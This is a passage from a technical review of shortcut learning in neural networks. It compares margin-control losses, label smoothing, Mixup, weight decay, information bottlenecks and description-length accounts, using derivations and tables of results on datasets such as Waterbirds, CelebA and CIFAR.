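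The equal-margin theorem does not cover these experiments, because the networks have more parameters than training examples. Many solutions with equal margins therefore exist, and some use the shortcut. Puli and colleagues relied on weight decay to choose among the equal-margin solutions.

They also had to adjust the losses, because more than 75% of the examples in each dataset belong to one class. Limiting all margins equally could lead a model to fit the common class first and overfit the rest, so they used different settings for the two classes. Ordinary label smoothing makes no such adjustment, so it might not do as well on these datasets even if it controls margins in the same way.

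Labelling errors limit the results on CelebA. Even when Puli and colleagues removed the shortcut by training a σ-damp model on equal numbers from each group, the model's worst-group accuracy was only 89%. Many of its apparent mistakes were mislabelled pictures, such as a blond man labelled as not blond.

### How much of the gain is tuning

Cross-entropy results depend heavily on the training settings, and Puli and colleagues use their theory to explain why. On CelebA, they tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Cross-entropy training reached a worst-group accuracy above 60% with only two of them, while training with any of the margin-control losses exceeded 70% with all eight. The best cross-entropy model was trained with a high learning rate and strong weight decay, and its loss was about 0.4 both on examples that followed the shortcut and on those that didn't. So these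 settings may work by keeping the margins small and similar, as a margin-control loss would.

If so, better tuning of cross-entropy training should close part of the gap. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and used group labels to choose the best. The table compares their results with Puli and colleagues' best margin-control result on each dataset, also chosen with group labels.

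| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy training (Puli) | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Cross-entropy training (Idrissi) | 79.7 | 85.5 | 61.3 |
| Cross-entropy with balanced classes (Idrissi) | 82.9 | 86.1 | 67.5 |
| Best margin-control loss (Puli) | 82.8 | 80.5 | 69.9 |

On Waterbirds, well-tuned cross-entropy training beat all four margin-control losses by at least 5 points. On CelebA, it was 3 points behind the best of them, and showing the model equal numbers of blond and non-blond pictures closed that gap. Margin control kept a clear advantage over plain cross-entropy training only on CivilComments. These results suggest that much of the 10-point gain on Waterbirds came from a weak baseline, though the margin-control losses might still do better than cross-entropy if they were tuned as thoroughly.

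The advantage without group labels is harder to attribute to other causes. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of cross-entropy training fell by an average of 15.6 points across these datasets and a fourth one.

The two-stage methods also score higher in other work. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists CNC at 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, compared with 68.0% and 81.1% in Puli and colleagues' runs. Puli and colleagues attribute the Waterbirds difference to the unusually strong weight decay behind the published CNC result, which makes the first model rely on the shortcut. Jo and colleagues' own method reaches 90.9% and 90.4%, but it uses the validation data's group labels to weight each training example, so it uses more information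 than a margin-control loss.

None of these three papers includes label smoothing in its comparison, so it is uncertain whether it raises worst-group accuracy on these datasets. In some other experiments, label smoothing made a model rely more on a shortcut.

### Shortcuts that survive margin control

Controlling the margin may not fully prevent shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue that large margins are not its only cause. They studied the squared loss, (1 − m)², which also controls the margin because it is smallest when the margin m is exactly 1.

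The analysis uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel splits what a network can learn into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue that determines how fast the network learns it. The remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time and η is the learning rate.

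Lim and colleagues applied this to linear networks and data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Patterns that match large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. These patterns also keep more influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

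π_k · ‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k · ‖μ_k‖²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters.

Suppose one cluster has 45% of the data, another has 5%, and both centres are at distance 1. If the examples in each cluster are identical, σ² is zero and both weights are 1, so cluster size makes no difference. If σ² is 0.25, the weights are 0.64 and 0.17. The network then responds much more strongly to the direction of the large cluster, although the squared loss does not reward large margins.

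This is consistent with the equal-margin theorem, because the stable feature in Puli and colleagues' task does not vary within a class. If it varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, its sign would still give the right label 98% of the time. But the linear predictor with the lowest squared loss would be 0.59 times the stable feature plus 0.33 times the shortcut z, because the shortcut helps even out the variation. The predictor's average margin would be 0.92 on examples where the shortcut is right and 0.26 on examples where it is wrong, and the predictor would classify only about 81% of the latter correctly.

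Lim and colleagues also proved that, as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, its decision boundary approaches that of the squared loss. The same follows for label smoothing with two classes. As α approaches 1, the best margin approaches zero, and near zero the loss is approximately a constant plus

(m − 2(1 − α))² / 8,

which is a squared loss with a smaller target. At the usual α of 0.1 the approximation is poor, so this limit doesn't settle how ordinary smoothing behaves.

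Lim and colleagues' evidence from photographs is weaker than their theory. They trained a network on Waterbirds with cross-entropy, squared loss and spectral decoupling, and compared its test predictions with the true labels and with "shortcut labels" that count a bird as a waterbird only if it is on water. With all three losses, the predictions matched the true labels about 82% of the time and the shortcut labels about 83%. On CelebA the figures were 95.1% and 95.3%. These gaps are small, and Lim and colleagues designed the shortcut labels by looking at what the network predicted for each group. The more informative result is that changing the loss made little difference. Puli and colleagues found a much larger effect for spectral decoupling on Waterbirds, but they measured worst-group accuracy and tuned the loss separately for each class.

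The features a network starts with can also matter. Lim and colleagues trained networks with cross-entropy to tell cats from dogs, using pictures in which 95% of the cats were dark and 95% of the dogs were light. A network that started from random weights relied mainly on the colour, while one first trained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, relied mainly on the animal.

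## Cases where label smoothing makes a model rely on the shortcut

A loss that pushes every margin towards the same value favours the features that vary least among examples of the same class. The stable feature varied least in Puli and colleagues' artificial task, but in *For Better or for Worse?*, Chidambaram and Ge (2025) studied data in which the shortcut varies least. They proved that label smoothing then makes a linear model rely almost entirely on the shortcut, while weight decay can keep it using a better feature. In their image experiments, models trained with label smoothing failed at every smoothing strength, and models trained with weight decay did much better. But ordinary training without weight decay failed too, so smoothing may not have been the cause.

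### Mixup, another way of softening labels

Chidambaram and Ge studied label smoothing together with Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples. It draws two examples, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and a random number λ between 0 and 1. The model then receives the blended input

z = λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂,

and its loss is

−λ·log p(y₁|z) − (1 − λ)·log p(y₂|z).

For example, if λ is 0.7, a cow picture and a camel picture become one picture that is 70% cow and 30% camel, and the target probabilities are also 70% and 30%.

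Mixup rewards steady outputs for much the same reason as label smoothing. A linear model's score for a blend is the same blend of its scores for the two pictures. If all cows get one score and all camels another, the score of a blend, like its target, depends only on λ and the two labels.

### The minimum-variance theorem

The theorem is about linear classifiers with two equally common classes. Chidambaram and Ge divide the input's dimensions into a steady feature, which varies little within each class, and a variable feature, which varies more.

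The proof for weight decay assumes that the variable feature separates the classes better, meaning that for any way of using the steady feature, some way of using the variable one gives every example a larger margin with the same total squared weight. It shows that cross-entropy training with weight decay then puts at least half of the squared weight on the variable feature. If more than half were on the steady feature, moving some of it to the variable one would raise every margin without increasing the total squared weight. The same holds for the max-margin solution.

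With label smoothing, the weight on the variable feature provably approaches zero as the steady feature's variance within each class approaches zero, regardless of which feature separates the classes better.

1. The smoothed loss is a convex function of the margin, with its minimum at a finite value (about 2.9 for α = 0.1).
2. The average loss therefore can't be lower than this minimum, and it exceeds the minimum by more when the margins vary more.
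3. A model that uses only the steady feature can set its average margin to the best value. Its loss then approaches the minimum as the feature's variance approaches zero.
4. Any fixed amount of weight on the variable feature keeps the margins varying, so it keeps the loss above the minimum.

Chidambaram and Ge prove the same for Mixup, for any symmetric distribution of λ that produces actual blends. (They state that the remaining weight is at most proportional to the steady feature's variance. The steps of the proof give only the square root of the variance, which also goes to zero.)

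The theorem is about a limit, so a feature that merely varies somewhat less than the others doesn't get all the weight.

In one of the paper's examples, the first coordinate is between 1 and 10 times the label and the second is always 0.1 times the label, so each separates the classes perfectly. With α = 0.1, a weight of about 29 on the second coordinate gives every example the margin that minimizes the smoothed loss. No weight on the first coordinate can do that, because that coordinate's size varies between examples. The max-margin solution has about 99% of its squared weight on the first coordinate, because a small weight there already gives a large margin. Models trained on 500 such points mostly followed this pattern. Those trained with label smoothing came much closer to using only the second coordinate than those trained with weight decay, and stronger smoothing increased this effect.

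A ten-dimensional version gives the clearest evidence that label smoothing itself causes the change. Five coordinates were always 0.1 times the label, and the other five varied between 1 and 100 times the label. The weight on the five variable coordinates fell quickly to almost zero as α rose above zero. With weight decay, it stayed well above zero at every strength. Both groups of coordinates reliably predicted the label, so this is evidence about which features a model relies on, not about errors on new data.

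The preference for steady outputs can also lead a model to use more features. In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou and colleagues (2023) found that Mixup can make a network learn a rare feature that ordinary training misses. Chidambaram and Ge point out that the rare and common features in that study are both constant within each class, so using both doesn't make the output vary.

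### A bound for any model

For non-linear models and more than two classes, Chidambaram and Ge prove a weaker result about outputs:

average loss ≥ lowest possible loss + C · V,

where V is the average variance of the predicted probabilities within each class and C is a positive constant. For Mixup, V is the variance among blends with the same λ and the same pair of labels. A model can therefore approach the lowest possible loss only if it gives nearly the same probabilities to all examples of a class. The bound doesn't identify the features that the model uses to do this.

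It also doesn't distinguish label smoothing from ordinary training. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about the KL divergence, gives the same kind of bound for hard labels. The difference is that hard labels allow very unequal margins with almost zero loss, and label smoothing doesn't.

To see whether real networks behave this way, Chidambaram and Ge trained ResNets on ordinary CIFAR images, with the same weight decay throughout. They measured how much penultimate-layer activations varied within each class on test images. Each cell gives the test error in per cent, then this variance.

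| Network and dataset | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 / 198 | 8.0 / 33 | 5.9 / 18 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 31.6 / 673 | 28.6 / 55 | 26.8 / 82 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 7.4 / 551 | 7.2 / 6 | 5.4 / 95 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 29.4 / 310 | 28.6 / 13 | 24.9 / 23 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 6.9 / 491 | 6.9 / 2,280 | 5.2 / 1,701 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 28.7 / 283 | 27.7 / 12 | 23.6 / 115 |

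Both methods lowered the variance in five of the six cases. The exception, ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, had very large differences between runs. The variance of the output probabilities fell in all six.

Chidambaram and Ge describe the link between low variance and low error as a correlation. It appears to be a loose one, since label smoothing produced lower variance than Mixup but higher error in four of the six cases in the table. The variance also depends on the overall size of the activations, so a network could lower it by shrinking all of them. Kornblith and colleagues' class separation index avoids that problem, and it also showed tighter classes with label smoothing.

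### One pixel that gives away the label

The first test with a shortcut used pictures from two CIFAR classes, such as airplanes and automobiles. Chidambaram and Ge set one colour value of the corner pixel in each training picture to 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. They left the test pictures unchanged. The other values in a picture typically had a magnitude of around 1, so the shortcut was faint, but it always matched the class in training.

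They trained linear classifiers with 20 strengths each of label smoothing (0 to 0.75) and weight decay (0 to 0.1), and with 20 settings of Mixup, averaging each result over five runs. The smoothed and Mixup models had high test error at every setting, while weight decay gave much lower error at every strength above zero. The pattern was the same for two classes from CIFAR-100.

Weight decay works here because the shortcut is so faint. Getting a margin of 1 from the corner pixel alone takes a weight of 10, which is 100 when squared. The other 3,071 numbers in the picture can provide a similar margin with a smaller sum of squared weights.

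The model also failed with a smoothing strength of zero, which is ordinary training. The theory predicts that ordinary training should eventually approach the max-margin solution and do better. Chidambaram and Ge suggest that it didn't because they used the Adam optimiser and probably did not train for long enough. So label smoothing did not prevent the failure, but the experiment does not show that it made the model worse.

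Adding weight decay to the smoothed models didn't help either, but Chidambaram and Ge report trying only 0.0005, about a tenth of the weakest setting that worked without smoothing. Stronger weight decay might have worked for the smoothed models too.

The high test error may also have a simpler cause than reliance on the shortcut. Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, however faint the feature is, so with the paper's settings the corner pixel's weight could have grown to about 10 on CIFAR-10. The pixel would then have added only about 1 to each margin in training. In an unchanged test picture, the pixel's value is typically around 1 and has little to do with the label, so it would have changed the margin by about 10 in either direction.

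Chidambaram and Ge report that the results also held when the shortcut was as small as 0.00001. With a weight of 10, such a shortcut would have had almost no effect on the training predictions, but the same weight would have harmed the test predictions just as much. The classifier may therefore have failed partly because it gave a large weight to a number that hardly varied in training.

### Faint background colours

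The second test used all ten MNIST digits and a small network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units. Each digit class had its own background colour, and in training the colour always matched the digit, unlike in the versions of Coloured MNIST described earlier. For testing, Chidambaram and Ge reassigned the colours among the classes, so a network that relied on colour would misclassify most test images.

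Tests over the same ranges of settings as before gave the same pattern of results. Label smoothing and Mixup gave high test error at every setting, including zero smoothing, while weight decay gave much lower error at every strength above zero.

The backgrounds were very dark, with colour values of at most 16 out of 255. According to Chidambaram and Ge, label smoothing also fails with brighter backgrounds, but weight decay works only when they are dark. Against a dark background, the bright strokes of the digit separate the classes better than the background does. Someone who does not know what the shortcut is cannot assume it is faint, and so cannot count on weight decay to avoid it.

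### Why equal margins helped in one case and hurt in the other

These failures don't contradict Puli and colleagues' theorem that equal margins make a linear model rely only on the stable feature. The theorem requires the shortcut to disagree with the label in at least one training example, and the corner pixel agrees with the label in all of them.

| | Artificial task | Corner pixel |
|---|---|---|
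| Size of the shortcut compared with other features | About 10 times as large | About a tenth as large |
| How often it matches the label in training | 90% | 100% |
| What gives every example the same margin | The stable feature | The shortcut |
| Result of losses that equalise margins | Nearly perfect test accuracy | High test error |
| Result of weight decay | At best about 50% test accuracy (in the version with 800 dimensions) | Much lower test error |

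The size of the shortcut explains why stronger weight decay made Puli and colleagues' model rely more on the shortcut but protected Chidambaram and Ge's. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weight-decay penalty for using a feature is inversely proportional to the feature's variance. A feature that is ten times as large therefore incurs a hundredth of the penalty for the same effect on the output. As a result, weight decay favours large features, whether or not they are stable.

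The shortcut's reliability explains the results of equalising the margins. A feature can produce equal margins if it is always right, but not if it is sometimes wrong, regardless of how large or faint it is.

### How reliable a shortcut has to be

A simple calculation shows what happens between 90% and 100%. It is an approximation that does not come from any of these papers. Near its minimum, the smoothed loss is roughly a constant plus a multiple of (m − m*)², where m is the margin and m* is the best margin. Suppose each feature, multiplied by the label, has a mean μ and a variance v, and that the features vary independently within each class. Minimising the squared loss then gives each feature a weight proportional to μ/v. Its average contribution to the margin is the weight times μ, which is proportional to

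μ²/v.

Making a feature ten times as large multiplies both μ² and v by 100, so its size makes no difference.

If the stable feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its ratio is 1/0.04 = 25. A shortcut that is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so its ratio is 0.64/0.36 ≈ 1.8. The stable feature then provides 25/26.8, or about 93%, of the average margin.

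The table gives this share for more reliable shortcuts. The last column comes from numerically minimising the smoothed loss itself, with α = 0.1 and a stable feature whose values follow a bell curve.

| How often the shortcut matches the label | μ²/v for the shortcut | Stable feature's share, approximate | Stable feature's share, exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 93% | 94% |
| 99% | 24 | 51% | 69% |
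| 99.9% | 249 | 9% | 26% |
| 100% | Infinite | 0% | 0% |

The approximation overstates the reliance on very reliable shortcuts, because the exact loss rises faster than the squared one when a margin is too small. With the exact loss, a model trained with a 99% reliable shortcut still classifies nearly all the exceptions correctly, but one trained with a 99.9% reliable shortcut gets nearly all of them wrong.

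The answer also depends on how much the stable feature varies. With a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier squared-loss example, its share against a 90% reliable shortcut is only about 69%. Reducing this variation, for example by cropping every picture to the animal, should therefore make label smoothing safer.

Holstege and colleagues reached the same ratio by studying whitening, which transforms the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate. After whitening, finding the max-margin solution means minimizing the sum of squared margins while giving every example a margin of at least 1, which discourages unequal margins.

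One derivation covers a stable feature and a shortcut that both vary a little within each class, in data with more noise dimensions than examples. The whitened solution then approaches weights in which the two features contribute to the average margin in proportion to μ²/v, and the size of the shortcut cancels out.

They also tested whitening on artificial data with a shortcut that was five times as large as the stable feature and 90% reliable. Accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than examples. For these data, the formula gives the stable feature about 98% of the average margin. Whitening would probably not help with the corner pixel, because weight decay discourages use of the pixel only while its values are small, and whitening would enlarge them.

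The same reasoning fits Kudo's test with redundant pieces of a digit. The pieces were random crops that differed from image to image, so a method that favours steady features would be expected to favour the complete digit.

### Larger models and natural shortcuts

Chidambaram and Ge tested shortcuts only in a linear classifier and a small network, and they added all the shortcuts themselves. They trained their larger networks on pictures with no added shortcut. Natural shortcuts usually have exceptions. In Waterbirds, for example, the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of the training pictures. If a shortcut is 95% reliable and the stable feature has a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula gives the stable feature about 85% of the average margin. Real backgrounds and real birds both vary much more than a fixed colour, which makes both less useful for equalising margins.

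In larger comparisons on natural images, Mixup did not fail as it did with the perfect shortcuts. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and trained more than 10,000 models. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 78.2% with Mixup and 69.1% with ordinary training. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) found almost no difference on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 87.6% with Mixup and 88.1% with ordinary training. On CelebA+, a second version of the dataset, the figures were 71.1% and 71.7%.

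Mixup changes the pictures as well as the labels, so its results may not carry over to label smoothing, which neither comparison includes.

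## When the shortcut is simpler than the feature that matters

Compression may not make models reliable, because it keeps whatever is easiest to encode, and shortcuts are often easier to encode than the features that matter. For example, a single corner pixel, like the one in Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, is much easier to detect than the shape of an airplane.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* that a bottleneck may keep the colour and drop the shape of a Coloured MNIST digit, because colour has lower entropy. They tested networks that send image features over a noisy radio link, using the same rates of wrong labels and matching colours as AC-CMNIST. Across six noise levels, accuracy on recoloured digits was 11–20% without a bottleneck, 13–18% with VIB and 55–67% with IRM. The bottleneck did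 not remove the colour, but colour also predicts the recorded labels better than shape does in these data, so a bottleneck would keep it even if both had the same entropy. On objects with coloured backgrounds and fewer wrong labels, VIB raised accuracy by 1 to 8 points.

The argument from entropy is also incomplete, because a network can store just the answer, as in Ahuja and colleagues' example with two stable features. Here the answer is whether the digit is below 5, which takes 1 bit, the same as the colour. But the rule for getting the answer is simple for colour and complicated for handwriting. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses "availability" to mean how easily a model can extract and use a feature, as distinct from how well the feature predicts the label.

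Real networks store more than the bare minimum, but in practice shortcuts still seem to go with less stored information. Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, trained idealised, infinitely wide networks to tell odd digits from even ones, with a white patch on every even digit. An upper bound on I(X;Z) rose at first and then fell sharply, and from about the time it fell, the loss on digits without patches got worse. When only some of the even digits had the patch, the bound settled at a lower value the more reliable the patch was. The experiment shows that low information about the input can be a symptom of shortcut learning, but not that a bottleneck penalty causes it, because these networks had no such penalty.

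### Two kinds of compression

An information bottleneck compresses the representation, whereas the minimum description length (MDL) principle limits the number of bits needed to write down the model, the rule that turns inputs into predictions.

The length of a model's description doesn't determine how much information the model discards from its input. A rule that copies the whole image has a very short description but discards nothing. A table with the labels of a million training images, half cows and half camels, takes about a million bits to write down, but its output for any image is a single bit.

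Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, connect the two kinds with a bound. If X are the training inputs, Z their representations and φ the trained encoder, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Z|φ) + I(X;φ).

The last term is the information that the encoder itself holds about the training inputs. It cannot exceed the average length of a code for the network's weights, so a network whose weights have a short code cannot have memorised much. The first term on the right is the ordinary bottleneck quantity for a fixed encoder. A short code does not limit that term, as the copying rule shows.

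Yang and colleagues also found correlations above 0.9 between a measure related to description length and the gap between training and test error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so a shortcut would work on both.

### Paying for a more complex rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict which feature a network will rely on. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the training images, while only the sender has the labels. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a rule p for predicting labels, then whatever extra bits the receiver needs to correct the rule's predictions. The total cost is

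L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y|x),

where L(p) is the length of the rule and the sum runs over the N training examples. The first part is a fixed cost, and the second grows in proportion to N.

In the example where the background matches the animal 90% of the time, suppose the rule "grass means cow" takes 100 bits to write down and a rule for recognising shapes takes 5,000. The background leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label and the shape leaves none. The table gives the total description length in bits.

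| Training pictures | No rule | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 147 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 569 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 47,000 | 5,000 |

Below about 190 pictures, sending the labels as they are takes the fewest bits, which corresponds to memorising them. From there up to about 10,400 pictures, the background rule takes the fewest bits, and after that the shape rule does. If the background matched 99% of the time, the shape rule would save only 0.08 bits per label and would need about 60,600 pictures to make up for its longer description. If the match were perfect, the two-part code would be shorter with the background rule however many pictures there were, although shape and background tied under the bottleneck objective.

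The exact bottleneck objective does not penalize a rule for being complex, so shape scores better than background whenever the background has exceptions. A two-part code would also favor shape given unlimited data. But a real network with a bottleneck trains on limited data, and the penalty does not make the shape rule easier to learn.

### When more data hurts

More data can also hurt, because a complicated combination of unreliable cues may predict the training labels better than the stable feature does. In that case, a network given enough data will learn the combination instead. Marty and colleagues therefore expect a network to rely on the stable feature only within a range of dataset sizes. With less data it uses a simple shortcut, and with more data a complex one.

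The experiment tested both ends of the window with images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether the digit is at least 5. The images come from two environments. In one, green goes with the low digits and red with the high ones, and in the other the colours are reversed. Some images also have a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels drawn from that environment's own list.

| | Simple shortcut | Complex shortcut |
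|---|---|---|
| Images from the larger environment | 75% | 50% |
| Wrong labels | None | 15% |
| Watermarks | None | 50 per environment |
| Simpler rule | Colour, right 75% of the time | Digit, right 85% of the time |
| More complex rule | Digit, always right | Colour and watermark, always right |

In the second set-up, neither the colour nor the watermark carries information about the label by itself. But the watermark reveals the environment, which determines what the colour means, so together they give the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. Using them instead of the digit saves 0.61 bits per label, but the network has to memorise 100 patterns.

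Nobody can compute the shortest description of a network, so Marty and colleagues estimated its length from learning curves. They shuffled every feature but one, trained networks on more and more examples, and tested each network on examples it had not seen. Their estimate is the total loss on these new examples beyond what the final network would have incurred. A "simple" feature is therefore one that the network learns from few examples.

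They then trained small networks with ordinary cross-entropy on the full data and shuffled each feature in the test images to see how far accuracy fell. In the first set-up, the networks switched from colour to digit as the training set grew. In the second, they relied on the digit most at intermediate training-set sizes, then switched to colour and watermark at larger ones. Across many variations in noise and the number of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

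This strongly supports the theory on this task, although the prediction is not fully independent of the result. The complexity estimate comes from how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature, so some agreement is expected. The networks also switched gradually, while the theory predicts a jump. Marty and colleagues point out that their theory assumes rules that use entirely separate features, whereas real tasks have many partly predictive features that interact.

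They suggest that limiting the training data can protect a model from complex shortcuts. To use this advice, one would have to know how much data is enough for the model to learn the stable feature but too little for it to learn the shortcut. There may be no such amount, because the model can start using the complex shortcut with less data than it needs for the stable feature. A bottleneck would not help in the second set-up. Colour and watermark together give 1 bit of information about the label and take 1 bit to store, while the digit gives only 0.39 bits, so the bottleneck would keep the shortcut. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, a bottleneck likewise discards the stable features.

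### A shortcut that suppresses XOR

Description length predicts which solution training should reach, but not how training reaches it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proved that a simple shortcut can hinder the learning of a feature that the network would otherwise have learned.

Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these numbers predicts the label on its own. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

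The network has one hidden layer and trains with ordinary cross-entropy on fresh examples at every step. If λ is far below 1/log d, the network ends up classifying almost all examples correctly when the shortcut agrees with the label, but almost none of the others. This takes about as much training as learning XOR would without the shortcut.

1. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially almost from the start. The weights on XOR can grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly a factor of √d.
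2. The network soon follows the shortcut on nearly every example, and the margins on the majority become large. In cross-entropy training, an example's influence on the weights shrinks exponentially as its margin grows.
3. The majority examples therefore almost stop changing the weights, and the XOR feature stops growing. The exceptions still have a large loss, but they are too rare to make up for this.

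The theorem needs exceptions that become ever rarer as d grows. If their share is fixed, the shortcut stops growing once the margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for 10% exceptions. In a simplified version with a single neuron, the XOR feature then grows exponentially at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ).

The rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%, so when exceptions are rare, the model can take a very long time to learn the stable feature. This fits the description-length account, in which the complex rule saves less description length per label as exceptions become rarer.

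In simulations with 100 dimensions, the network learned XOR when exceptions were common enough, but it also kept the shortcut, with some neurons specialising in XOR and others in the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already found in experiments that easier shortcuts slow the learning of the stable feature, and that networks keep the shortcut afterwards.

A feature's strength, as well as its complexity, affects how early a model learns it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives that the shortcut grows faster than the stable feature at the start of training only if the shortcut's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the stable feature's strength. If α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, a 90% reliable shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the stable feature.

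### Where the shortcut enters the network

If networks keep both features, it matters where in the network the stable one gets lost. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied this by training different parts of a network on different data. They made a clean version of each dataset, where the shortcut did not predict the label, and a skewed version, where it nearly always did. The shortcuts were a small digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA.

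They split each network into six blocks of layers and measured two effects on the clean test images:

- **Encoding** is how much of the extra error disappears when the first blocks learn from clean data while the later ones learn from skewed data.
- **Forgetting** is how much of the extra error remains when the first blocks learn from skewed data while the later ones learn from clean data.

The table shows how much each part of ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet contributes to these effects, as a percentage of the total extra error.

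| Dataset | Error, clean → skewed training | Encoding: blocks 1–4 / 5 / 6 | Forgetting: blocks 1–4 / 5 / 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corner digits | 4.3% → 25.3% | 85 / 16 / 0 | 5 / 19 / 76 |
| Waterbirds | 2.1% → 18.2% | 65 / 35 / 0 | 5 / 29 / 67 |
| CelebA | 5.9% → 19.4% | 30 / 65 / 6 | 4 / 16 / 80 |

The last block, the final linear layer, contributes almost nothing to encoding, so training it on skewed data does little harm if the layers below it have learned from clean data. But it accounts for most of the forgetting. On Waterbirds, training only the final layer on clean data would remove about two thirds of the extra error, so the penultimate layer must still contain much of the information needed to recognise the birds, and the final layer does not use it.

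The pattern was similar in three other kinds of network, but the details varied with the dataset and architecture. No single block accounted for the whole effect, and Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that methods that adjust particular layers would have to be tailored to each case.

### Keeping every predictive signal

If the stable feature often survives in the penultimate layer, compressing that layer could remove it. The workshop paper *Learning Robust Representations via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, by Jeong, Yu and colleagues, argues that minimising I(X;Z) can remove useful signals once a shortcut is predictive enough. Their full paper, *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (2023), proposes keeping every signal related to the label, not just the smallest sufficient set.

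Their method splits the encoding of an image X into two parts, Z for the classifier and Zₙ for the nuisance, and maximises

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) − I(Zₙ;Y) + α I(X;Z,Zₙ).

The first two terms are the ordinary bottleneck. The third keeps information about the label out of Zₙ, and the last rewards Z and Zₙ for together containing enough to reconstruct the image. To reconstruct a cow standing on grass, Z or Zₙ must encode the grass. Because the grass predicts the label, the third term should keep it out of Zₙ, which leaves Z to encode it.

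The argument does not rule out a different encoding. When the background matches the animal 90% of the time, Z can hold only the shape while Zₙ records whether the background is the usual one for that animal. That record is independent of the label, and together with the shape it determines the background. This encoding scores higher on the objective than one in which Z holds both features, because Z stores less.

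The paper's supporting lemma also needs another condition. It covers altered images that still contain all the label information, and concludes that Z will hold all of that information if Z and Zₙ together determine the image, Zₙ carries no information about the label, and Z and Zₙ are independent. XOR is a counterexample. If the image consists of two random bits, the label is whether they differ, and Z and Zₙ each hold one bit, then all three conditions are met but Z alone carries no information about the label. The conclusion does follow if Z and Zₙ are also independent given the label.

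A trained network may still store redundant features in Z, because encoding the background directly is easier than comparing it with the animal, so the experiments are more informative than the lemma. Jeong and colleagues add three losses to VIB, which penalize reconstruction errors, a second network's success in predicting the label from Zₙ, and dependence between the two parts. The table gives error rates in per cent for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10-C has the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C, and the last three columns are newly assembled test sets for the same classes.

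| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy training | 6.1 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 18.3 | 23.7 |
| VIB | 6.0 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 23.6 |
| Nuisance-extended bottleneck | 5.0 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 15.5 | 22.2 |
| PixMix | 5.4 | 10.3 | 13.1 | 16.6 | 23.2 |
| Both | 4.7 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 14.8 | 22.1 |

PixMix, which mixes training images with pictures of patterns and fractals, helped more against corruption than the nuisance-extended bottleneck did, but less on the new test sets. The nuisance-extended bottleneck improved on VIB by 2.9 points on corrupted images and 1 point on ordinary ones, so being a better classifier overall doesn't fully explain its gain on corrupted images.

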